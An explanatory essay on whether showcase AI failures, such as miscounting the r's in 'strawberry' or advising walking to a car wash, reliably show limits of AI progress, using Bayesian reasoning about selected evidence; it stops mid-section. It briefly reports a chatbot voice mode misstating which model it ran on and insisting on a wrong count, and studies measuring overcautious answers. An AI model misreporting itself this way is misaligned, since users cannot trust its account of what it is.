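# Whether showcase failures of AI systems are reliable evidence about the limits of their progress

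## What a showcase failure is and what people infer from it

A showcase failure is a mistake by an AI system that someone picks out and publicizes to show what such systems cannot do. Two famous examples are from 2024, when Google's AI search summaries recommended gluing cheese to pizza and eating at least one small rock a day. People who publicize these failures usually argue that a system that makes such mistakes must be far from doing anything that takes real intelligence, and may never get there.

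Researchers also study failures on a large scale. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLLMs* that by early 2025, more than 30% of papers on language models, the technology behind chatbots, discussed limitations. Most of this work covers many cases at once, whereas a showcase failure is a single case that somebody chose because it was striking.

### The strawberry question

The best-known example is from the summer of 2024, when people asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT how many r's there are in "strawberry" and it answered two instead of three. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, a blog post by legoktm (2024), quotes a dialogue in which the user asked about the two halves of the word separately. ChatGPT counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry" and added them up to three, but still answered that the whole word had only two.

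Other chatbots made the same mistake, though not every time. In the comments on *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, one reader noted that "raspberry" and "loganberry" got correct answers. Another had asked Google's Gemini the question, and one of the several drafts it offered was correct.

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, called the prompt, and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. It picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next piece well across an enormous body of writing, called the training data. The model usually picks partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer and then a wrong one, as with the Gemini drafts. Researchers turn the randomness off when they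 want repeatable results.

The pieces are called tokens, and most are longer than a letter. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 divides "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". Capitalizing the word or putting a bracket before it changes the division, and the variants listed in the paper involve 22 different tokens. The model receives each token as a number, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. The model must have learned this from its training data, separately for each token that can contain the letters. Cambridge Mathematics compares counting letters this way to counting the chocolates in a box when one can see only grouped sections.

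It is less clear than popular accounts suggest how much of the mistake this explains. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on questions about the letters in words. In the counting tasks, the number of tokens in a word was barely related to whether a model answered correctly (an average correlation of −0.05 for counting a given letter). The true count (−0.31) and the length of the word (−0.21) mattered more. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) found a larger role for tokens in a related task, giving the length of a word. Where results differed significantly, models usually did better on random strings of letters, which split into shorter tokens, than on English words of the same length.

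There is also evidence that models have more access to a word's letters than the token explanation implies. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained simple classifiers to read the letter count from the internal activity of small models, and found it in the early and middle stages of processing. Components near the output then suppressed the correct count in favour of a wrong one. A similar conflict can appear in the written reasoning of larger models. In a transcript in *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a model spells "strawberry", finds r's at positions 3, 8 and 9, and then writes, "I must be wrong because I remember strawberry having two Rs", though its final answer is three. So tokens contribute to the mistake, but something like a stored wrong answer can too.

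People soon used the mistake in arguments about AI. A social media post that Language Log reproduced introduced it as "the screenshot I show everyone who tells me they're using AI". A commenter there concluded that such a program cannot learn to do better because it is fixed once built. A year later, when OpenAI's GPT-5 miscounted the b's in "blueberry", a thread on Hacker News, a technology forum, quoted an article that contrasted the miscount with company leaders' talk of AI taking over the world. A reader in the thread tried the same question and got the right answer. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, summarizes such arguments: "How can AI take your job? It can't even spell strawberry!"

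Newer models mostly answer correctly when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". Rabe and colleagues reported that by November 2025 the most advanced ones got it right when asked directly but still made mistakes on slight variations, such as "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r. Reports conflict even on the original wording. The news site Dataconomy (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 still answered "two" that December. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Google's search summaries said the word "Google" contains p's, at a time when models were solving historic problems in mathematics.

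### Three conclusions from one mistake

"AI can't count letters" can mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

- **A limit of a model** is something one particular system cannot do, however anyone asks it. Example: GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in mid-2024, cannot count the r's in "strawberry".
- **A limit of a method** is something no system built in a given way can do, at any size or with any amount of training. Example: no language model that reads tokens can count letters.
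- **A limit of progress** is something AI research as a whole will not achieve, or not within a stated time. Example: no AI system will count letters dependably by 2030.

A wrong answer establishes a limit of a model only if other wordings, further attempts and a chance to work in steps would not have helped. This was not true of GPT-4o. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) notes that ChatGPT counted three r's correctly if the user first asked for a list of the letters and then for the r's in the list. On Uzan and Pinter's benchmark, GPT-4o correctly answered 89% of the questions about how often a letter occurs in a word. It was able to count letters, but it had a real defect in reliability, which is the share of attempts at a kind of task on which a system succeeds under ordinary use.

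Inferring a limit of the method from a failure also requires assuming that every system built that way shares the cause, and that neither training nor size removes it. The blogger minimaxir (2025) saw that this can be checked. If language models are fundamentally incapable of counting letters, all of them should fail on "blueberry", not just GPT-5. The older question about "strawberry" had already produced evidence against such a shared limit. In Language Log's *AI counting again*, one version of Google's Gemini 2.0 found two r's in the word, while another version and Grok 2, a rival company's model, correctly found three. Rabe and colleagues write that any modern language model architecture can learn how its tokens are spelled, given the right data, so reading tokens does not prevent a model from being trained to spell.

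The evidence on whether scaling fixes these failures is mixed. Scaling means making models larger and training them with more data and computation, and developers have relied on it for much of their progress. In one family of models that Larni and colleagues tested, accuracy at giving a word's length rose from 70% at 2 billion parameters to 96% at 27 billion. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) likewise describes a usable signal about letters that grows with scale. Datta and colleagues, however, saw no improvement in letter counting between 2 and 9 billion parameters, with scores close to guessing, though their test was hard because the models had to give the count immediately, without spelling the word first. A better candidate for a lasting weakness is another task that Larni and colleagues tested, in which models had to copy out the text between two numbered character positions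 in a document of several hundred words. The best score was under 7%. But all eight models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so even this result doesn't show whether the limit lies in the method or only in those models.

Even if the method did have the limit, progress would be limited only if researchers kept using the method unchanged for the period in question, and they rarely do. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, worked through intermediate steps before answering and gave the correct count of three, after about 22 seconds by the *Primer*'s account. Rabe and colleagues altered the input stage so that each token carries information about its spelling, which raised a small model's accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%. That is still poor, but the data were the same and the computation almost the same, so the improvement came from the change in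 design. Chatbots can also write and run a short program that counts letters exactly. The blogger joiningdots, in *No LLM will achieve general intelligence*, takes the growing number of models combined inside ChatGPT as a sign that a language model alone will never match human intelligence. Even if that is right, it is a claim about the method, and the products the post describes are already more than a language model alone.

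The Language Log commenter who held that the program could never learn shows how easily people merge the steps. A finished model is fixed, except for what it can pick up within a conversation. But its developers can train it further or replace it, and forecasts about AI are mostly about the replacements.

Few jobs require counting letters, so Sarkar's line about jobs also assumes that the miscount is a symptom of a weakness that impairs the work people are paid for. It might be, but neither the screenshot nor the fact that the task is easy for a child can establish that.

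### Warnings, diagnoses and forecasts

People display failures for different purposes, and a failure can suit some purposes but not others. Someone who shows a colleague the strawberry screenshot may only want to warn them not to trust the tool's answers without checking. The warning is justified if a system the colleague might use makes the mistake now, regardless of what next year's systems will do.

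Engineers want to know what causes a failure. Rabe and colleagues used the miscount to motivate a different input stage, and Datta and colleagues studied letter counting because it is small enough to trace through a model's layers. A mistake can be ideal for this work even if it is rare and harmless in practice. Kostikova and colleagues write that studying limitations helps people use models safely and find where research is needed, and that tracking failures over time shows whether the field is dealing with them.

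Some displays of failure have little to do with evidence. Sarkar points out that nobody typing the strawberry question needs the answer. They want something to share and discuss, so a correct reply would disappoint them.

The disputed use of showcase failures is forecasting, where people infer from a failure what AI systems will be unable to do later, or how long they will take to learn it. Bored Panda's *57 Times AI Was Confidently Wrong In The Funniest Way Possible* (2026) describes a forum whose members share screenshots so bad that they do not believe AI is "taking over the world anytime soon". The screenshots may be genuine, but the prediction about timing still needs support.

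*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 video in which a content creator asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". It answered three, spelled the word out correctly, and stuck to three through repeated objections. It had also said it was running on GPT-6, OpenAI's newer model. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but had not done so in this case. The video therefore has almost no value as evidence about the limits of GPT-6, let alone its successors. It is still an excellent warning, and if anything a stronger one, because users cannot easily tell which model is answering.

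### Two views of the same record

Both sides of the debate can accept everything above about "strawberry". They disagree about whether only a wrong answer to that question should count as the same failure happening again, or whether a wrong answer to any similar question should count too.

On one view, displayed failures mislead people about where AI is heading. People choose them because it looks absurd to fail at a task that is effortless for humans, who read letters. A program that reads tokens faces a different task, so its mistake is weak evidence of how it will do on work that humans find hard. Anyone who in 2024 judged models' mathematical promise by the miscount would have been badly wrong about the models Yank-Jacobs describes. The fixes have also been ordinary: more training, room to work in steps, and a call to a short program. minimaxir found it hard to believe that a year of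 work and hundreds of millions of dollars spent on training had brought no progress on such trivial tasks. Sarkar, who is not defending the technology, wants researchers to stop using these examples because they crowd out genuine failures and make those failures look frivolous.

On the other view, a displayed failure is an example of a general weakness, and fixing the example leaves the weakness in place. Rabe and colleagues saw signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself, but a misspelled or invented word could still bring the miscount back. After "strawberry", people posted failures on "blueberry" and then "seventeen", and on other puzzles, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. In the comments to Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024), the linguist Mark Liberman told a reader tired of explaining tokens that the explanation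 doesn't show why developers keep applying a method to problems on which it repeatedly fails. Datta and colleagues call letter counting "a systematic weakness rather than an isolated failure". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has published lists of such failures, bases his argument in Communications of the ACM on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Researchers at Apple found that models built to reason in steps could not solve it reliably, and one of the researchers told Marcus that supplying the solution procedure did not help. Someone who takes this view will test a new model on a word nobody has posted yet, even if the model gets "strawberry" right.

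## How much one selected failure should change a belief

How much a displayed failure should change a belief depends on how the person found it. If someone tries one new word and a chatbot miscounts its letters, that is good evidence that the chatbot often makes this mistake. If someone tries 500 words and posts the only miscount, the full test shows that the mistake is rare, but the screenshot looks the same.

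### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75%, for instance, is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change anyone's belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out that people who start from different odds can still agree on how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence. An enthusiast and a sceptic about AI can therefore agree on how much a screenshot of a failure should change their odds, even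 if their final odds differ.

Suppose a chatbot's error rate on some kind of question is either 1%, which makes it reliable, or 20%, which makes it unreliable. Someone draws ten such questions at random, and the chatbot gets two wrong. If the error rate is p, the probability of exactly two errors is 45 × p² × (1 − p)⁸, where 45 is the number of ways to place two errors among ten questions. This gives 30.2% for the unreliable chatbot and 0.42% for the reliable one, a likelihood ratio of about 73. Someone who began by thinking the two error rates equally likely should now be almost 99% sure that the chatbot is unreliable.

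### A failure found by searching

Suppose someone tries 500 questions in search of a mistake and reports only that they found one. The reliable chatbot gets all 500 right with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the search finds at least one mistake with probability 99.3%. With the unreliable chatbot, it almost certainly finds one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.007, which would raise a 50% belief that the chatbot is the unreliable one to 50.2%. The mistake is real, but the search would almost certainly have found one in either chatbot.

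| Questions tried | Chance of finding a failure, 1% error rate | Chance of finding a failure, 20% error rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 89.3% | 9.3 |
| 50 | 39.5% | over 99.9% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 63.4% | over 99.9% | 1.6 |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 1.007 |

The public tries far more than 500 questions. If a million people each ask a chatbot one question, and it errs once in 100,000 answers, the chance that nobody sees a mistake is about 1 in 22,000. The strawberry screenshot therefore could not show how often GPT-4o miscounted letters, which had to be measured with a benchmark like Uzan and Pinter's.

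Researchers run into the same problem when they build tests out of failures. In a common design, people write questions while interacting with a model and keep the ones it gets wrong. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, observes that if a model ever makes an error, someone can build a test of this kind on which it scores zero. Someone could do the same to a careful human, because the official answer to many language questions is only the majority's judgment, and any individual sometimes disagrees with it. Bowman found papers that cited results from such tests, for example to support a claim that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how the questions were chosen. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) describes recent benchmarks that use a milder version of this design, dropping any question that enough models in a panel answer correctly.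 It calls scoring models on questions chosen with their own outputs "a form of circular analysis".

The general principle is that the evidence includes the way someone collected it. According to Kotzen, in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, most philosophers accept that people should always update on their complete evidence, though they disagree about how to apply this. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The essay's answer is that this could mean almost anything, and the arithmetic bears it out:

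- If the person chose those three flips before looking, the report favours the heads-biased coin by 8 to 1.
- If they always name every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the report favours the tails-biased coin by 16 to 1.
- If they name three heads whenever there are at least three, the report favours the heads-biased coin by only about 1.4 to 1.

Even honest people can pass on unrepresentative failures. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) presents a mathematical model of a sender who knows several true anecdotes and chooses which to pass on. Even when the sender's preferences differ only slightly from the receiver's, the sender tends to choose anecdotes from the extreme end of the range. The receiver knows this and allows for it, so the anecdote is not misleading on average, but it is less informative than a typical one would be. People who see a screenshot of an AI failure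 rarely know how many other answers the sender saw, so they are less able to allow for the selection.

### When a found failure is informative

The same essay on filtered evidence warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument. A selected failure can still be strong evidence in several situations.

A selected failure is stronger evidence when the search for it was short. In the example, a failure on the first question gives a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the unreliable chatbot. Each correct answer before the first failure cuts that ratio by about a fifth, so a first failure on the sixteenth question or later favours the reliable chatbot. If the first failure comes on the thirtieth question, it favours the reliable chatbot by about 24 to 1. Reporting the length of the search can therefore strengthen a critic's case, but it can also weaken it if the search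 was long.

Some failures are found after only a short search. In 2022, a popular way to improve the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 was to add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Marcus reports in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the computer scientist Ernest Davis defeated this trick on his first try. Davis asked when a cow that had died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 reasoned through the question and answered nine months. A failure found on the first try is much better evidence than one found after a long search. But Davis had years of practice at writing questions that defeat such systems, so his result is better evidence of how easily an expert could make GPT-3 fail than of how often ordinary users would see it fail.

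A long search can also be informative if the searcher reports all of it. In 500 tries, the reliable chatbot makes about 5 mistakes and the unreliable one about 100, so the number of mistakes distinguishes them even though finding one mistake does not. Marcus and Davis reported about 150 examples for GPT-3 and 14 for the image generator DALL-E 2, and published their full data. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did something similar on a larger scale in *Humanity's Last Exam*. They asked experts for questions that leading models could not answer and logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000, or fewer than one in five, stumped the models. GPT-4o's score of 2.7% on the exam itself gives a very different impression, because the exam was built from 2,500 of the questions that had stumped the models.

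The strength of the evidence also depends on which error rates we compare. A failure found in 500 tries barely distinguishes an error rate of 20% from one of 1%, but it is very strong evidence against an error rate of one in a million. A system that good would fail at least once in 500 tries only about 0.05% of the time, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the 1% error rate is about 2,000. If a company says its system practically never gives a dangerous drug dose, one dangerous dose is a serious objection, even if someone searched hard for it.

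Finally, the searcher can ask the question again. Unlike the original failure, the results of these reruns are not selected, so they are new evidence. If mistakes were random slips at a rate of 1%, ten more failures in ten reruns would be almost impossible, so that result would show that the system consistently fails on that question. To learn whether it also fails on similar questions, the searcher must try variants.

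For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started with widely shared failures from social media and wrote new questions of the same types, such as counting objects in pictures, following simple instructions and spotting false premises. Each question had three variants that changed names, order or layout but kept the task the same. The researchers put all 544 questions to 18 models, six times each.

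In these results, failing one question only weakly predicted failing very similar ones. Among the twelve best models, when a model made any error in a group of four related questions, it usually (in 61% to 85% of cases) erred on only one of them and answered the other three correctly all six times. Models also did not always repeat a failure when the same question was rerun. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

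Different models often failed the same question. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three variants drew only 11 wrong answers in total. A screenshot of several rival chatbots making the same mistake is therefore weaker evidence about the general task than it looks, because their shared failure may come from something peculiar to that question.

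### Retesting only the old mistakes

Selection can also make AI seem to improve faster than it does. Suppose a system gets each of 100 questions right half the time, at random. It will miss about 50 of them. If someone later tries only those 50 on an identical new version, it will get about 25 right and seem to have fixed half of the old failures. The new version would also miss about 25 of the questions the old one got right, but nobody asks those again. A retest of all 100 would show about 50 right, as before.

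The blogger Scott Alexander retried six questions that GPT-3 had once failed and found that a newer version got four right. Davis, quoted by Marcus, noted that because Alexander tested only questions the old version had missed, "he couldn't detect backsliding". Davis ran the newer version on the full set and found a smaller improvement, with some answers getting worse.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an unchanged model can appear to improve or decline. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, the same 200 mathematics problems twice, with no training in between and with deliberate randomness turned off. The model seemed to have learned 6 problems and lost 9. Most of the changes arose because the servers processed many requests together, which can slightly alter a model's output. When the researchers repeated the comparison with requests sent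 one at a time, the number of changed results fell from 16 to 4. They also tested the model on harder competition problems with randomness on, and it failed 25 of them in all 128 attempts. In another 128 attempts at each of those 25, it solved 7 of them, exactly once each. Anyone who retested only those 25 would have concluded that the unchanged model had learned to solve more than a quarter of them.

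When Phan and colleagues built their exam, they rejected questions that leading models could answer. Models still scored above zero on the remaining questions, partly because a model can miss a question once and get it right the next time. The researchers cautioned that small rises from near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

The remedy is to retest every question, including those the old system got right, and to rerun the old system alongside the new one. Any gains the old system makes when rerun show how much of the apparent improvement is due to chance. Real progress still shows up after this correction. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) compared runs by different models on the same set of coding tasks. On average, two runs differed on 21% of tasks, and most of the differences were newer models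 solving tasks that older ones had failed. If the differences had been pure chance, gains and losses would have roughly balanced.

### Selected successes

Demonstrations of what AI can do need the same scrutiny. The best-known sample from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, an early language model, was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which OpenAI labelled "machine-written, 10 tries". A system that writes a good passage 10% of the time has a 65% chance of producing at least one good passage in ten tries, and a system that does so half the time has a 99.9% chance. A good passage selected from ten tries therefore favours the better system by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, whereas an unselected one would favour it by a ratio of 5.

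In a footnote to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged "some meta-cherry-picking" because staff had chosen the GPT-2 samples by hand. OpenAI also estimated that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics, and said it could do poorly on technical ones. That rough success rate was better evidence about the model than the hand-picked story about unicorns.

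Selection also distorts model rankings, though less obviously. The model at the top of a leaderboard is usually both good and lucky, so its score tends to overstate its ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly split 500 coding tasks into random halves, picked the winner on one half and checked its score on the other. On average, the winner scored about 2 percentage points higher on the half used to pick it.

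AI's selected successes in mathematics have been spectacular, but the record of them has the same gap. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, calls announced solutions to open problems "a numerator without a denominator", since nobody discloses how many problems the systems attempted. It cites a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that people announce successes but not failures. Logging every attempt would supply the denominator. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, a database of AI attempts on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős showed success rates of 1% to 2% in early 2026. Choosing the problems beforehand also supplies the denominator. Epoch AI had Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main website on Erdős problems, choose 68 difficult and interesting ones still open in August 2026. With a budget of $300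 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other AI systems solved none.

A success rate of 3% on problems that mathematicians had left unsolved is still remarkable. A system without mathematical ability would almost never produce a correct proof of an open problem, however many times it tried. One proof is therefore overwhelming evidence against the claim that AI cannot do such work, even if a thousand attempts failed first, but it is weak evidence of how often AI will succeed. A failure found by searching is strong evidence against near-perfect reliability, but it reveals little about whether the system can do the task.

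### What a report of failures needs to contain

Bowman proposed that anyone who describes a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. Using the calculations above requires more detail than this.

A report of a failure should first give the number of attempts, including the successful ones, because without it a reader cannot tell a ratio of 20 from a ratio of 1.007. It should also explain where the questions came from, because a set written to cause mistakes, unlike a random sample of real users' questions, cannot be used to estimate how often users will see mistakes. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark was designed to cause mistakes, since they kept only questions and variants that at least one model in a panel had got wrong. Most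 of the 18 models they later tested came out after they had finished collecting questions, so the selection was at least not aimed at those models in particular.

Failures also need to be checked, because a search for wrong answers also collects questions with a wrong answer key, which a model appears to fail when it answers correctly. If 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and a search for failures keeps all 30 but only 160 of the rest, the share of wrong keys rises from 3% to 16%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers, even though experts had reviewed the exam. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), the researchers ruled out causes such as swapped values,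 wrong signs, different units and ambiguous wording before counting a failure as evidence of the limits of what models can do. They also left their most instructive example out of the statistics, because they had chosen it for the variety of its errors.

Results should come with reruns, variants and the settings, including the exact model, the date, any tools the model could use and how much it could reason before answering. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 92% chance of answering all four related questions correctly four times each when it reasoned at length, and a 74% chance when it reasoned briefly. If a screenshot leaves out the reasoning setting, readers can't tell which way the model was run.

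The last requirement is a human comparison, which people tend to skip when a question looks easy. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each of 315 original questions with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the participants got 80% right. On one question about an event that never happened, for example, three of the four wrongly named a real treaty. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three people had solved, along with any that were ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer. People scored 91% on the original questions that remained. The finished benchmark consists of questions chosen because people find them easy and models get them wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98% on it, with one attempt per question.

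## Whether a wrong answer shows a missing ability

An AI system that answers a question wrongly may lack the ability the question calls for, or it may have the ability and fail to use it under the conditions of the test. This uncertainty applies even to errors that nobody went looking for. Similarly, a person who adds up a restaurant bill wrongly can usually still add. They may have misread a figure or lost their place, and would do better on a second try with a pencil.

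### Performance and competence

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they say on a given occasion. People stumble over words and lose track of long sentences without having forgotten their grammar. For AI systems, performance is what a system does on a given occasion, and competence is what it can do under suitable conditions.

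The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). His main examples were programs that label photographs. Researchers can make images that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that these programs confidently label as animals or household objects. The programs have to pick a label from a fixed list, whereas a person can say that the picture shows nothing, so the strange labels may not mean that the programs' vision is completely unlike ours. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou made people choose among labels too, most participants picked the program's label more often than chance would predict. Firestone recommends making such comparisons "species-fair" by giving both sides the same constraints or by fitting the task to each.

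The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), describe two mistakes people make when judging language models by human standards. The first is to treat a failure as proof that the model lacks an ability, without checking whether something else caused it. The task may make extra demands, the model may have to answer before it has done enough computation, or another process inside the model may interfere. In letter counting, for example, ChatGPT did better when it could list the letters first, and Datta and colleagues found model components that suppressed a correct count. The second mistake is to deny that a model is competent because it succeeds in a way no human would.

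Ordinary research designs can test people and models under unequal conditions. One comparison that Millière and Rathkopf discuss tested people and language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, and the models did worse. But the people had received instructions and practice, while the models saw only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few worked examples first, they did about as well as the people, or better.

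In *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen used early experiments with GPT-3 to argue that sampling a model's output can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Users had noticed that GPT-3 gave straight answers to nonsense questions, such as how many eyes the sun has, and concluded that it could not recognize nonsense. Another user then added a few examples to the prompt in which nonsense questions got the reply "yo be real". GPT-3 began giving that reply to new nonsense questions and still answered most of the sensible ones.

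The rule needs two qualifications. A success proves knowledge only if a lucky guess is unlikely, and on a question with two possible answers a lucky guess is quite likely. People can also use the rule to excuse any failure, since nobody can try every prompt. Someone who claims that an ability is present but masked can make the claim testable by naming the obstacle and predicting that removing it will help, as long as the new prompt doesn't give away the answer.

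### The car wash question

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 models correctly chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 were right some of the time.

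The share of right answers was about the same in both rounds, 21% and then 20%, but the single run in the first round gave a misleading result for many individual models. Ten of the 42 models that failed it were right at least once in the ten reruns, and one of them was right six times. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first run but wrong in all ten reruns. It had reached its right answer for the wrong reason, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. Even ten wrong answers in a row do not prove that a model never gets the question right, since a model that is occasionally right could easily miss all ten.

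Some people had objected that humans would fail the question too, so Wunderlich had a survey company put it to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% said "drive". GPT-5 did about as well, with seven correct answers out of ten, and only seven of the 53 models did better. The other 28.5% of people probably knew that the car had to be at the car wash but answered too quickly. It is reasonable to explain a model's occasional errors the same way, but inattention is a poor explanation for a model that says "walk" ten times out of ten.

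In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with different instructions before the question. Jo ran each version 20 times, with the distance set at 100 metres. The model was never right without instructions, and telling it that it was an expert adviser did not help. Adding facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the score to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order raised it to 85%, although they contained no new facts. With these instructions, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 evidently had the relevant knowledge, and used it once it had to write down the goal before answering.

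Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, reached a similar view from a larger test that July. They call the failure salience bias, meaning that a prominent detail, such as a distance, leads a model to calculate instead of checking whether the plan can work at all. Their benchmark has 1,145 requests that invite planning but depend on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. These rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected and rewrote the requests to make a model fail. Models did worse when a request contained more irrelevant numbers, which fits the idea that the numbers distract them.

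Wu and colleagues then retested four of the models on the cases where each had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway. When asked only about the underlying fact, each model gave a sound answer in over 90% of these cases. The researchers conclude that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence". But they did not retest the requests where a model had never noticed anything wrong. For DeepSeek-R1, one of the four, those made up 60% of the benchmark, while the retested cases made up 16%. The models may well have the knowledge in those untested cases too, but the researchers did not check.

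A right answer can mislead as well. A model may say "drive" because it has worked out that the car must be there, or only because it leans towards driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separated the two by asking questions in pairs. In one version a hidden requirement applies, and in the other a small edit removes it, for instance by changing a couch that someone needs to move into a lamp. The score is the share of trials in which a model takes the demanding option when it is necessary, minus the share in which it takes that option when it is not. A model that always says "drive" gets zero. These are some of the results for 100 such pairs:

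| | Takes the demanding option when needed | Takes it when not needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on the usual kind of test but came fourth of ten on the paired one. The human scores are somewhat too high, because the researchers kept only questions that most raters agreed on.

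The pairs also cast doubt on whether prompts can fix the problem. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction on four models. One kind, which resembles Jo's, was to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model gave a statistically reliable improvement, of 0.04. Jo had tested only the version of the question in which driving is right, so some of the gain Jo found could have come from a greater tendency to choose driving, although the task lines suggest that this doesn't explain all of it.

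In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven models leaned towards each answer. Driving is correct at every distance, but six of the models favoured walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, much as they did when the destination was a coffee shop. The need to bring the car shifted them towards driving, but not enough to override a short distance. This describes the defect more precisely than saying that the models have no common sense or that they "knew all along".

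Newer models' answers to the original question are no longer very informative. A scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* said that the viral examples had stopped working because the models had learned them. One answer that Opper later published cited reports about which models pass the test. Fresh questions of the same type were still hard for the models that Li and colleagues tested in July 2026. The average model chose driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. The best models of late 2026 do much better on this kind of question. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98% on the questions that Kelly and colleagues modelled on viral failures. However, those questions are not paired with versions that remove the requirement, so the score does not rule out the overcaution that Li and colleagues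 found.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The most debated case of this kind came from researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
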